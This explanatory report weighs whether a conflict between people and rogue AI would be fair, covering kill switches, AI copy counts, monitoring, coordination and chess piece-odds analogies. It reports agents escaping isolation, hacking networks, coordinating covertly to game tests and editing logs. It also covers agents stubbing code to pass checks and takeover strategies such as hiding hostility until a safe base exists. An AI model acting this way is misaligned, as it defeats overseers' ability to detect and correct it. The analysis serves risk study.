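# Would a conflict between people and AI be a fair contest?

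## What would a conflict between people and AI be, and what would make it fair?

A conflict between people and artificial intelligence (AI) would be a struggle in which AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them and people try to stop them. This has not yet happened on a large scale. Computer scientists, philosophers and politicians argue about who would win, and much of the argument comes from two contradictory intuitions.

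On one view, the cleverer side must win. The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The publisher's description of the book, on the bookseller's site Schweitzer Online, includes the words "The contest wouldn't even be close". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book as likening people to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". Other writers compare people to dodos facing sailors. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks experts' statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Twelve speakers argued that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity, but only four spelled out the argument that a gap in intelligence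 leaves people unable to control, bargain with or resist the machine.

The opposite view is that people can always pull the plug, because AI runs on machines that people own and that need electricity. A reviewer in The Spectator argued that a machine that had to trick or bribe people would be showing its weakness, because "we could still pull the plug". Specialists hold this view with qualifications. Nicolas Papernot, a professor of computer security in Toronto, explains in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an AI system can stop it by cutting off its computing power, though this becomes much harder once the system has spread to machines elsewhere. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Canberra, thinks an emergency shutdown is possible for a centralised system that its operator fully controls, but doubts that it would reach everything once AI programs can act on other software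 and machines. Amar Ujala's *एआई किल स्विच*, a Hindi news article of September 2026, describes an American bill that would require the leading AI companies to build a means of rapid shutdown and would let the Department of Homeland Security use it in special circumstances. The bill has not advanced in the House of Representatives.

Donald Trump denies that there would be a contest, so he belongs to neither camp. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world", he said in September 2026, according to HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax*.

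### What there is to fight, or to unplug

Most of the systems in question are built around an AI model, a program that has learned its behaviour from examples. According to Kraus, engineers make a large language model by arranging billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures, then running a fairly simple procedure that adjusts the numbers over months as it works through trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, determine what the model does, but nobody can look at 500 billion of them and tell how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

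A model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it, but it does nothing until a computer runs it. Each running instance of a model is called a copy. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, so stopping one does not stop the others. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a robot. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, although both may run on the same weights.

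All this happens in data centres, which are buildings full of chips and servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. As Amar Ujala explains, an advanced AI runs on thousands of servers in several data centres around the world, with backups that take over when one part fails, so there is no single plug to pull. Thierry Poibeau of the French research organisation CNRS adds in the NDTV article that no one person controls AI as a whole.

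An AI system that acts against the will of those responsible for it and resists correction is a rogue AI.

### Three opponents

People who disagree about the outcome of such a conflict often have different AI systems in mind, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

The only AI opponents that exist are the systems of 2026, and they can misbehave. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got around the barriers meant to keep them apart, and agents from the group broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. HotHardware reports that they set up a hidden message board to work out how to pass impossible test tasks, tried to hack OpenAI's own networks and edited access logs to hide what they had done. An operator can stop a rogue 2026 agent by cutting off its computing power if the agent still runs only on the operator's machines, as Papernot says. Geoffrey Hinton,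 one of the founders of the field, thinks this won't work in the long run. He says in Business Today's *A kill switch won't save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say* that a superintelligent AI would be able to persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it.

Human-level AI can do roughly what a skilled person can do at a computer. One such system would be about as frightening as one skilled person, so the worry is how many there could be. Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time anything far beyond human ability appears, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects the combined thinking capacity of AI to dwarf humanity's if AI progress accelerates sharply. At this level, both sides could plausibly gain from a bargain, since each could hurt the other badly. The philosopher Simon Goldstein therefore limits his analysis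 in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to this middle range. He argues that much weaker systems would pose little risk, and that much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than a person has to bargain with an ant-hill.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky and Soares set the bar higher, describing a machine "smarter than humanity collectively". Their claim that an AI opponent would use strategies no human can foresee applies only to such a machine. Kraus notes that they do not worry about any AI that currently exists, so the cavalry regiment analogy does not apply to the systems of 2026. Likewise, a company's ability to switch off its agents today is very weak evidence about a superintelligence.

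Real systems may fall between these types, or be much stronger in some fields than in others. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that an AI would not need to beat people at everything to be as dangerous as a superintelligence. It would need only what he calls crucial capabilities, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. An AI in the right position may not need superhuman ability in even one field, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary intelligence.

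### How a conflict could end

Goldstein counts as war "any large-scale, violent, sustained conflict, fought for the sake of achieving some goal". He says the AI side might be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or something like a union or government of different AI systems.

His definition is a little narrow for the question of who would win, because AI could win without violence. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. In another, a company follows the advice of its strategy AI until the company is too powerful for society to stop, while code that the AI wrote quietly sabotages everyone else's AI projects. It therefore seems better to define a conflict as any sustained struggle, violent or not, between people and rogue AI over who decides what happens. The gradual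 hand-over becomes a conflict when people try to take a decision back and the systems resist.

People might win such a struggle with little harm by noticing a rogue AI early and shutting it down. Researchers worry about worse outcomes, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of control in which people live on but AI systems rule against their will. In an AI takeover, AI gains this kind of lasting control, whether or not people die out. Both outcomes fit the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk, quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". By that definition, even a comfortable life under permanent AI rule could be an existential catastrophe if people could never again choose a different future.

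An attempt at takeover can do terrible damage even if it fails. Sotala explains why an AI might act before it was sure of success. Suppose that two AI systems could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer either prepares, the more likely it is that the other moves first, so each has reason to act when its own chances are best, even if they are slim. He imagines several such systems breaking loose and doing catastrophic damage before people contain them. He says a single premature attempt might kill hundreds of millions of people. Institutions shaken by one such disaster would also be less able to deal with the next out-of-control AI.

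A conflict could also ruin both sides. Yudkowsky once wrote that losing to a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replies that this describes a way for people to lose but doesn't show that the AI would win, since "both sides could lose." A winner has to survive in a condition to pursue whatever it was fighting for, and the group argues that an AI that killed the people who keep the electricity on might be killing itself.

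The same holds for people. Papernot expects switching off AI to become more disruptive as businesses and institutions come to depend on it, because cutting the computing power would also stop their legitimate work. A government that switched off every data centre in the country would defeat any AI confined to them, but hospitals and public offices might then be unable to work properly.

The prospect of shared ruin does not make people safe either. AI Impacts assumes an opponent whose long-term goals give it a reason to survive, but admits that murder-suicide exists among humans. An AI that did not care about its own survival, or was wrong about what it needed to survive, could make people lose even if it had no chance of winning.

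### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for a lead so large that the other side can no longer prevent defeat. Sotala quotes Bostrom as defining it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination".

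This standard is demanding, and it changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

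It can be hard to say even in hindsight whether anyone has had such a lead. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online group that read Bostrom's book together, one participant suggested that the United States had one in the first year of the atom bomb. He thought it could have struck Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union could have withstood the damage, since it had only recently survived the loss of much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing, and losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. A third agreed but added that a government with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not gamble, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might.

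Sotala thought the focus on domination left out too much, so he defined a weaker notion, the major strategic advantage. This is a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI with such an advantage could devastate the world and still be contained or destroyed. Evidence that an AI could kill millions is therefore evidence of a major strategic advantage, but it takes a further argument to show that the AI could rule.

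### What "fair" could mean

"Fair contest" has no standard definition. In sport, the phrase implies common rules and a referee. A war between people and AI would have no referee, and Goldstein doubts that the two sides could agree even on limits that human enemies sometimes respect, such as sparing cities, because AI systems may have no cities of their own. This report therefore judges fairness by the balance of strength and leaves aside who deserves to win. It uses three tests, which cover most of what people seem to mean when they call a fight fair or say it is no fight at all.

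The sides should be comparable in their total means, since a side that is very weak in one respect can make up for it in another. AI's faster thinking and people's ownership of the power stations both count toward the total, as do numbers, weapons, money, factories and allies. Each of the opening intuitions considers only one of these factors.

In a fair contest, even an observer who knew what each side had would be unsure who would win. Goldstein writes that AI abilities are hard to measure and that the war would involve new kinds of weapons, so the two sides could easily disagree about their chances. But uncertainty that comes from ignorance doesn't make a contest fair. If a heavyweight boxed a child behind a curtain, the audience might be unsure of the result, but the fight would still be unfair. Yudkowsky would not hesitate to name the winner, at least if the opponent were a superintelligence.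 He told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist's chance of dying at the hands of AI was 99.5 percent. Kraus considers such confidence premature, since nobody yet knows how hard it is to give AI the right goals or whether a rogue AI would succeed in seizing power. Kraus may well be right, but the contest could still turn out to be hopelessly one-sided once those questions were answered.

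Each side should also be able to recover from a first setback. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people won't be able to do this against superintelligence, because what engineers learn from AI too weak to kill everyone will not carry over to the first AI that can, and a mistake with that one is final. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp break between the weaker AI and the stronger one. To recover from a defeat, the AI side would need at least a surviving copy of its weights and machines to run them on.

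A contest can pass one test and fail another. Two duellists with identical pistols have equal means and an open outcome, but neither gets a second chance. A guerrilla army is far weaker than the state it fights, but it can recover from repeated defeats and keep the outcome in doubt for years.

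## What strengths and weaknesses does each side have?

People would begin a conflict with nearly everything that has decided wars, including weapons, fuel, factories and the right to give orders. A rogue AI would begin with the ability to work fast and copy itself easily, and with whatever access people had already given it.

### Who owns what at the start

| Resource | What people hold | What an AI could draw on |
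|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Armed forces own and command them | Drones or aircraft, if armed forces let AI steer them |
| Energy | Companies and states own power stations, grids and fuel | The supply of the data centre it runs in |
| Chips and data centres | Companies and states own them | Machines that people let it use or fail to protect |
| Money | People, companies and states hold it | Earnings from online work, theft, or help from allies |
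| Legal authority | Governments, courts and police exercise it | None of its own; it would usually need people to own things on its behalf |
| The AI itself | The developer holds the weights and can change or delete them | Any copy of the weights outside the developer's reach |

Greater skill might partly make up for this shortage, and robots might one day let AI do physical work. But on the first day of a conflict, an AI that needed tanks, electricity or money would have to get them from people through work, persuasion or theft.

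However, people can lose control of machines they still own, for example when someone steals a server's password. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the law could even shield an AI. If human allies rented a building and servers for it, the place would officially be human property, and the authorities might find it very hard to notice anything wrong. People's advantage is therefore greatest early on, while a government can still find the machines and cut them off with an ordinary order.

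### Speed

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on AI risk, estimates that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, takes about ten seconds to write a paragraph of 600 tokens. For comparison, a human programmer writes about 300 lines of code in a day.

A larger example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work. The figures are self-reported by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who has an interest in them because he works for Anthropic, the AI company that owns Bun and made the Claude model that did the translating. Over 11 days Sumner, the only engineer, ran about 50 agent workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote or repaired code, two others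 looked for faults and another made corrections. At the peak about 64 agents worked at once and wrote some 1,300 lines a minute. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, an Anthropic product that runs on Bun. He takes this as a sign that the new version is in use on millions of devices. His check provides no evidence about the cost or the estimate of a year.

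Much of the gain in calendar time seems to have come from running many agents at once and through the night. Between two and three in the morning on 6 May, for example, the agents saved 306 separate sets of changes. Each agent may not have been faster than an engineer. Sixty-four agents working day and night for 11 days would put in about 17,000 hours, whereas three engineers put in about 6,000 hours in a working year. The comparison is rough because the agents had pauses and many of them only checked the work of others.

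Bun was also a favourable case. The old program described exactly what the new one should do, and it came with a test suite of more than a million checks. The agents could use these to check their work without asking anybody, but they would have no such tests in a war.

AI's speed helps only with the part of a job that AI does. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a job a hundred times faster than people, who do the remaining tenth at their usual pace. The whole job then goes about nine times faster, since 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/100) is about 9.2, and even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an example at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck.

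A rogue AI would skip human review but still have to wait for deliveries, machines and experimental results. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that no amount of thinking will reveal how a cell ages without experiments. Nintil calls this a good argument, but replies that an AI could still attack computers and use money from the attacks to pay for secret research.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

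Karnofsky argues in his essay that AI systems could defeat people without being cleverer than them. He assumes that human-level AI systems exist and work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves aside why they would do so.

Karnofsky points out that developing an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the American armed forces with their reserves, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money as programmers, scientists or traders, use it to rent more machines, and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until there were billions. Karnofsky compares them to a population on another planet, about as large and skilled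 as ours, that tries to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about such a population.

Karnofsky accepts that if the AIs' hostility became obvious to everyone, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers, which would drastically reduce the number of AI copies. The copies would therefore have to behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, which he calls an AI headquarters. Human allies might provide one, or the copies might hide inside a company's own data centre while appearing to do their jobs. From there they could build strength until people hesitated to attack them, as people now hesitate to attack many fairly small countries.

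The argument is weakest here, because three hundred million copies on their developer's machines might all run in a handful of buildings, where a few orders could stop them, while three hundred million people live spread over a country. Numbers help the AI side little until it has a refuge, and it must find one while people still own everything around it. Karnofsky would answer that the copies could wait, because companies would keep adding more of them as long as this was profitable, and would give them more and more to do.

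He also doesn't think people would be safe if they limited human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers. The other computers would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped copy would have little competition for those machines and could multiply on them, perhaps with a few human allies renting them for it.

### How many copies could run?

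The number in Karnofsky's argument comes from a short calculation. Researchers measure computing in operations, each of which is one simple sum or multiplication. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

copies that can run for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds).

Karnofsky puts the training compute at 10³⁰ operations and the compute needed to run one copy of the AI at 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 3.15 × 10²¹ per year. The training compute would therefore be enough to run about 320 million copies for a year.

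Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a scenario in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. His figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training compute is ten times its central estimate of what would be available that year. Both choices raise the number of copies. With the central estimates for these two inputs, 10¹⁵ and 10²⁹, the formula gives only about 3 million. But that correction isn't quite fair, because on the report's figures 10²⁹ operations would probably be too few to train such an AI. Karnofsky says that using the central estimates throughout would give more copies at a later date, presumably because a larger training run needs a larger computer, which can then run more copies.

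Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run a human-level AI looks reasonable compared with a real model. By Nintil's figures, GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations per token and writes about 60 tokens a second. That is about 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, a fifth of Karnofsky's estimate. But GPT-3 was far below human level, and nobody knows how much computing power a human-level copy would need.

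Training compute is the input furthest from present practice. The largest published estimate for an existing model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy takes the same compute to run, the formula gives about 160,000 copies. That is the size of a large company or a small army, far from a rival to humanity.

| Running cost per copy (operations per second) | Copies after training with 10³⁰ operations | Copies after training with 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
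|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 1.6 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 320 million | 160,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 16,000 |

The estimated running cost could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the AI population could be anywhere from the size of a mid-sized country's to nearly half of humanity's.

A deeper limitation of the formula is that it relies on the size of a training run, which is only indirect evidence of how many chips someone has to run copies on. A computer that did the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days could run about 640,000 copies at a time, four times as many as the formula gives, because the formula spreads 90 days of work over a year. If the owner bought nine more such computers to serve customers, it could run 6.4 million copies without training anything new. Conversely, a company that had spent its whole budget on rented chips for the training would have no chips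 to run copies on until it got more money. The number of copies that could run during a conflict is the total speed of the chips that can run the model, divided by the computing speed one copy needs. Governments that wanted to limit the size of an AI population would do better to count those chips than training runs.

Memory also limits how many AI agents can run at once. GPT-3's weights took up 350 gigabytes. Nintil estimates that its training cluster, supposedly 1,024 chips with up to 32 gigabytes each, could hold only about 90 copies of them. Based on speed alone, the essay says the cluster could have run 125,000 agents producing a token a second, though its own inputs give closer to 83,000. But 90 is too low, because one copy of the weights can serve many conversations at once, as when thousands of customers use the same chatbot. Each conversation also needs some memory of its own, so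 the real number would lie somewhere between these estimates.

According to Nintil, the lower number is not reassuring, because even one system that had at least human ability, thought faster, remembered more and could therefore plan better would be enough to cause trouble. If it could break into other data centres, the number of copies would no longer depend on the computer that trained it.

Many AI agents are already at work in 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* cites Anthropic's own figures, which show about 30,000 agents at any one time doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform in August. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. That is nearly a fifth of 160,000, on one platform at one company. But these agents are not human-level copies, and Anthropic does not rate Claude as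 fully autonomous in any area of the work it measured. Outsiders also have little means of checking such figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on AI's part in AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

### Memory and copied skills

An AI model starts work with much of the public written record in its weights, more than any person has read, and a computer can store later information without gradually forgetting it the way people do. But models recall their training imperfectly, and their weights do not normally change while a copy is working. What the copy learns on the job has to fit into its working memory, the text it can take into account at one time. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* lists up to 1 million tokens of input (more than half a million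 words) and up to 128,000 tokens of output for Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models of 2026.

Bun's source code would not have fitted within that limit, since it ran to more than 5 million tokens, at a guess of ten tokens a line. Before the translation began, Sumner had Claude write a guide to translating common patterns and a long table of how the program used its memory, which all the agents could consult. Human organisations use manuals and files for the same purpose. An engineer who has worked on a program for years has an advantage over such an agent, because she remembers much of the program and retains what she learns from one day to the next.

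Unlike human skills, an AI's skills can be copied. A surgeon trains for a decade or more, and her skill is lost when she dies. Once one copy of a model can do a job, every copy can, at no cost beyond the hardware. If a human-level AI learned to run a chemical plant from a computer, there would soon be as many AI plant operators as the available chips could run.

The skill that spreads so easily among AI systems in 2026 is mostly programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from early that year, which found that software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale and that other industries were only starting to try them.

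### The same flaws in every copy

Copying an AI model copies its faults as well as its skills. If an input makes one copy misbehave, it will probably do the same to other copies, whoever is running them, so an attacker who finds such an input may be able to use it against every copy. People vary more, so a lie that fools one guard may not fool another.

Sumner's agents showed on a small scale how similarly copies can behave. About two minutes after he set them to work on all 1,448 files of Bun, several had used commands that hid or deleted one another's unfinished work. Later he told them to get the program past its first automatic check, and they began replacing faulty parts with empty placeholders. He edited the instructions, and a few hours later the agents had stopped, which is probably faster than a manager could get 64 people to drop a bad habit.

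Copies of an AI can catch each other's mistakes when they have different information. Sumner gave each reviewing agent the new code without the writer's reasoning and told it to assume that the code was wrong, and the reviewers found many real faults. They missed nineteen known faults, which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most of these came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Human reviewers might easily have missed the same faults, so they aren't clear evidence of a blind spot shared by the writer and reviewers.

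People can also study and change an AI opponent in ways they could not with an enemy army. They can run a copy thousands of times in invented situations to see how it reacts, look for patterns in its inner workings, retrain it, or delete it. Studying a model works only in part, since even engineers cannot work out how it will behave by inspecting its weights, and people can retrain or delete only the copies they hold. If one copy escaped, its developer could still search an identical copy for weaknesses that the escaped one probably shared. The escaped copy could undermine this by retraining itself, if it had enough computing power, and a superintelligence might well find its own flaws before people did.

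Large numbers of agents are harder to supervise, and people can watch as many as Anthropic runs only through other machines. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed over a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and only about 50 cases a week reach a person.

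### Coordination

Copies of one model could coordinate better than people if they had the same goal. They exchange messages quickly, speak every major language and have no careers to protect. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which nine agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. The company says they closed 97 percent of the task's performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But the agents spent a combined 800 hours on the problem, at a computing cost of about $18,000, and two people working normal hours would spend about 80, so the result is better evidence that AI labour is cheap than that agents work together better than people.

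OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission in the July 2026 attack, but copies with the same weights are not a single mind. Each copy has access only to its own working memory. The agents working on Bun accidentally wiped out each other's work because they couldn't see what the others were doing, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused it.

AI copies that conspire would also run risks that a team doing ordinary work does not. If the copies plan over a shared channel, an overseer may be able to read their messages or join in by posing as another copy. A technique that let copies check one another's intentions might also let people check those intentions. Karnofsky assumes that the AI side cooperates, and his numbers matter much less if it doesn't.

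People coordinate slowly. Nearly two hundred states, some of them enemies, divide the weapons and legal authority on the human side. To close the last data centre running a rogue AI, a government might need the consent of a rival that suspected a trick. Decisions within one country can also take a long time, as the American bill on rapid shutdown shows. Slowness does offer some protection, because if several officers must agree before anyone fires a missile, an AI would need to deceive more than one of them.

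Physical needs such as sleep also slow people down. Staffing a post day and night takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, while a single copy of an AI could do it without a break.

People also learn badly from war. In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the U.S. Army War College argue that an expert's intuition is reliable only in a predictable setting, with repeated practice and quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters often have these conditions and make fast, good decisions. Commanders seldom have them, and those who decide badly may die before they can learn from it, whereas a military AI can survive its mistakes more easily. Hill and Gerras also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that even crude statistical methods predicted at least as accurately as clinical experts.

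Meehl's methods, however, relied on records of many similar cases, and no such records exist for a war between people and AI. A rogue AI would also lack experience of such a war, though all its other copies could learn from the first one's defeat if news of it reached them.

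## Does the more intelligent side win?

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their confidence on precedent. In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, a page on their book's website, they imagine that the dodos of Mauritius made films about the human invasion. The films might give the sailors a weakness to offset their guns and steel, such as a fit of existential despair during which the dodos could peck them to death. The real sailors had no such weakness, and the dodos lost. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an army with machine guns usually beats one without them, and that people like to talk about the exceptions because they make better stories. They expect the same pattern with AI systems that can copy themselves thousands of times and think ten thousand times as fast as a person.

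Low intelligence was not the dodo's only weakness. It lived on one island and bred slowly, and the sailors who landed there did not depend on it for survival. The pigs and rats they brought probably did more damage than the sailors themselves. Rats are also far less intelligent than people, yet people have fought them for centuries without getting rid of them, because rats are numerous, widespread and quick to breed. Humans are also numerous and widespread, but they breed slowly, as the dodo did.

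The machine gun is an even weaker example, because it is equipment that people would have on the first day of a conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a superintelligence would soon make or take better weapons, but the dispute is about whether it could do so from such a poor starting position.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, thinks chess is a poor model for a conflict with AI, as he explains in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Yudkowsky and Soares often make this comparison, and chess programs have outplayed the best people for decades. But in chess, both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Both also start with the same pieces, so even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive. A rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies in nearly everything except intelligence.

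Chess players can test part of this objection with piece odds, a long-used handicap in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If a player's rating is d points below the opponent's, the player can expect this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)).

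A player 400 points behind can therefore expect about one point in eleven games. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts his own rating at about 1100 and the chess program Stockfish 14's at 3549. With equal pieces, the formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million.

When the chess engine Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, and when it played without two bishops, he won two out of four. When it was missing only a rook, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to get his first win, so he won about 2 percent of the time. He lost all of the few games he tried with Stockfish missing only a knight.

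He tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full side has 39 points and Stockfish without its queen has 30. An even exchange takes the same amount from both sides, so his lead stays at 9 points but grows in proportion to what is left. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, the count is 27 to 18, and his lead has grown from 30 percent to 50 percent. Exchanges also leave Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

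The result at rook odds seems surprising, since a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. But a rook starts the game stuck in a corner and is most useful near the end, so titotal played the opening on practically equal terms with Stockfish. He had usually lost most of his lead before his extra rook could do anything. People could have the same trouble in a conflict with AI, because soldiers and missiles do nothing against a rogue AI until somebody knows where it is running and orders an attack.

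Extra pieces also help a weak player less than a strong one. When titotal was a child, his father could beat him while playing without a queen. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster whom titotal quotes, thinks starting a knight ahead is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 points when the players are eight years old. Children lose pieces by accident so often that an extra one hardly matters. By analogy, people's material advantage would be worth much less if they did not understand what the AI was doing.

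titotal admits that his experiment gives little idea of how large an advantage people would need against a real AI. He thinks it would have to be far more than 30 percent more people, since generals have often beaten much larger armies. A war also involves secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which he expects to favour the more intelligent side. But people's lead could be enormous if they caught a rogue AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and computers. It is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm", he writes.

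One of his readers replied that catching the AI early is also a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would hide the fight until it had won. That is a good reply if the opponent is a superintelligence, but it is less convincing for the systems of 2026. OpenAI's agents edited access logs during their July attack on Hugging Face, and people still found out.

### Programs that specialise in playing from behind

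Stockfish was not at its best in these games. A normal chess program looks for the move that works best against strong replies. A side that is behind will lose to strong replies anyway, so its best move depends on what its opponent is likely to overlook. Kaufman gives an example in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), an online discussion. One move gives up a rook, which against a grandmaster is like resigning. Another allows a checkmate that even a grandmaster might miss. Suppose the grandmaster misses it one time in four and the game is then level. Giving up the rook scores nothing, while allowing the checkmate scores an eighth of a point on average.

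The developers of the free chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) have built versions that play this way. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes one that was trained on games at knight odds against a program that imitates strong human players. This version then played an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, or 83 percent of the points. The best earlier result against grandmasters at that handicap and pace was 33 percent, by the program Komodo Dragon, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches.

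Leela has since faced stronger players and given larger handicaps. The results in the table come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) and Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, which covers a November 2025 event. Hikaru Nakamura is one of the best players in the world, especially at blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

| Leela plays without | Opponents | Pace | Result for Leela | Leela's share of the points |
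|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 | 88% |
| A rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% |
| A rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | Slow (90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move) | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |

Some of these scores overstate the program's strength. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, recalls that Nakamura planned to play only three games at knight odds, lost two of them and kept playing in the hope of a second win, but never got one. He talked throughout and had not prepared his openings. Ordinary online games may be even less reliable evidence. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning get bored and move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay. It also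 suggests that many players copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual.

The Jerusalem event was a stricter test. Nineteen strong players competed for prize money at a chess club, under conditions that ruled out cheating. Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once.

Leela's success at rook odds suggests that titotal's results make a material lead look safer than it is. Kaufman explains that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges, because it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. Leela avoids them, which makes it harder for opponents to trade pieces, the method that worked so well for titotal. The five people who won at rook odds in Jerusalem managed to simplify the game, but they had to play almost perfectly. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with more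 than 90 percent.

The better calculator has a larger advantage in a complicated position. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in his life, beat the chess engine Leela after several failed attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Near the end, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. Similarly, people who confine a rogue AI to a few machines with few connections might be able to check everything it could do next, but they could not do this if it could move freely across the internet.

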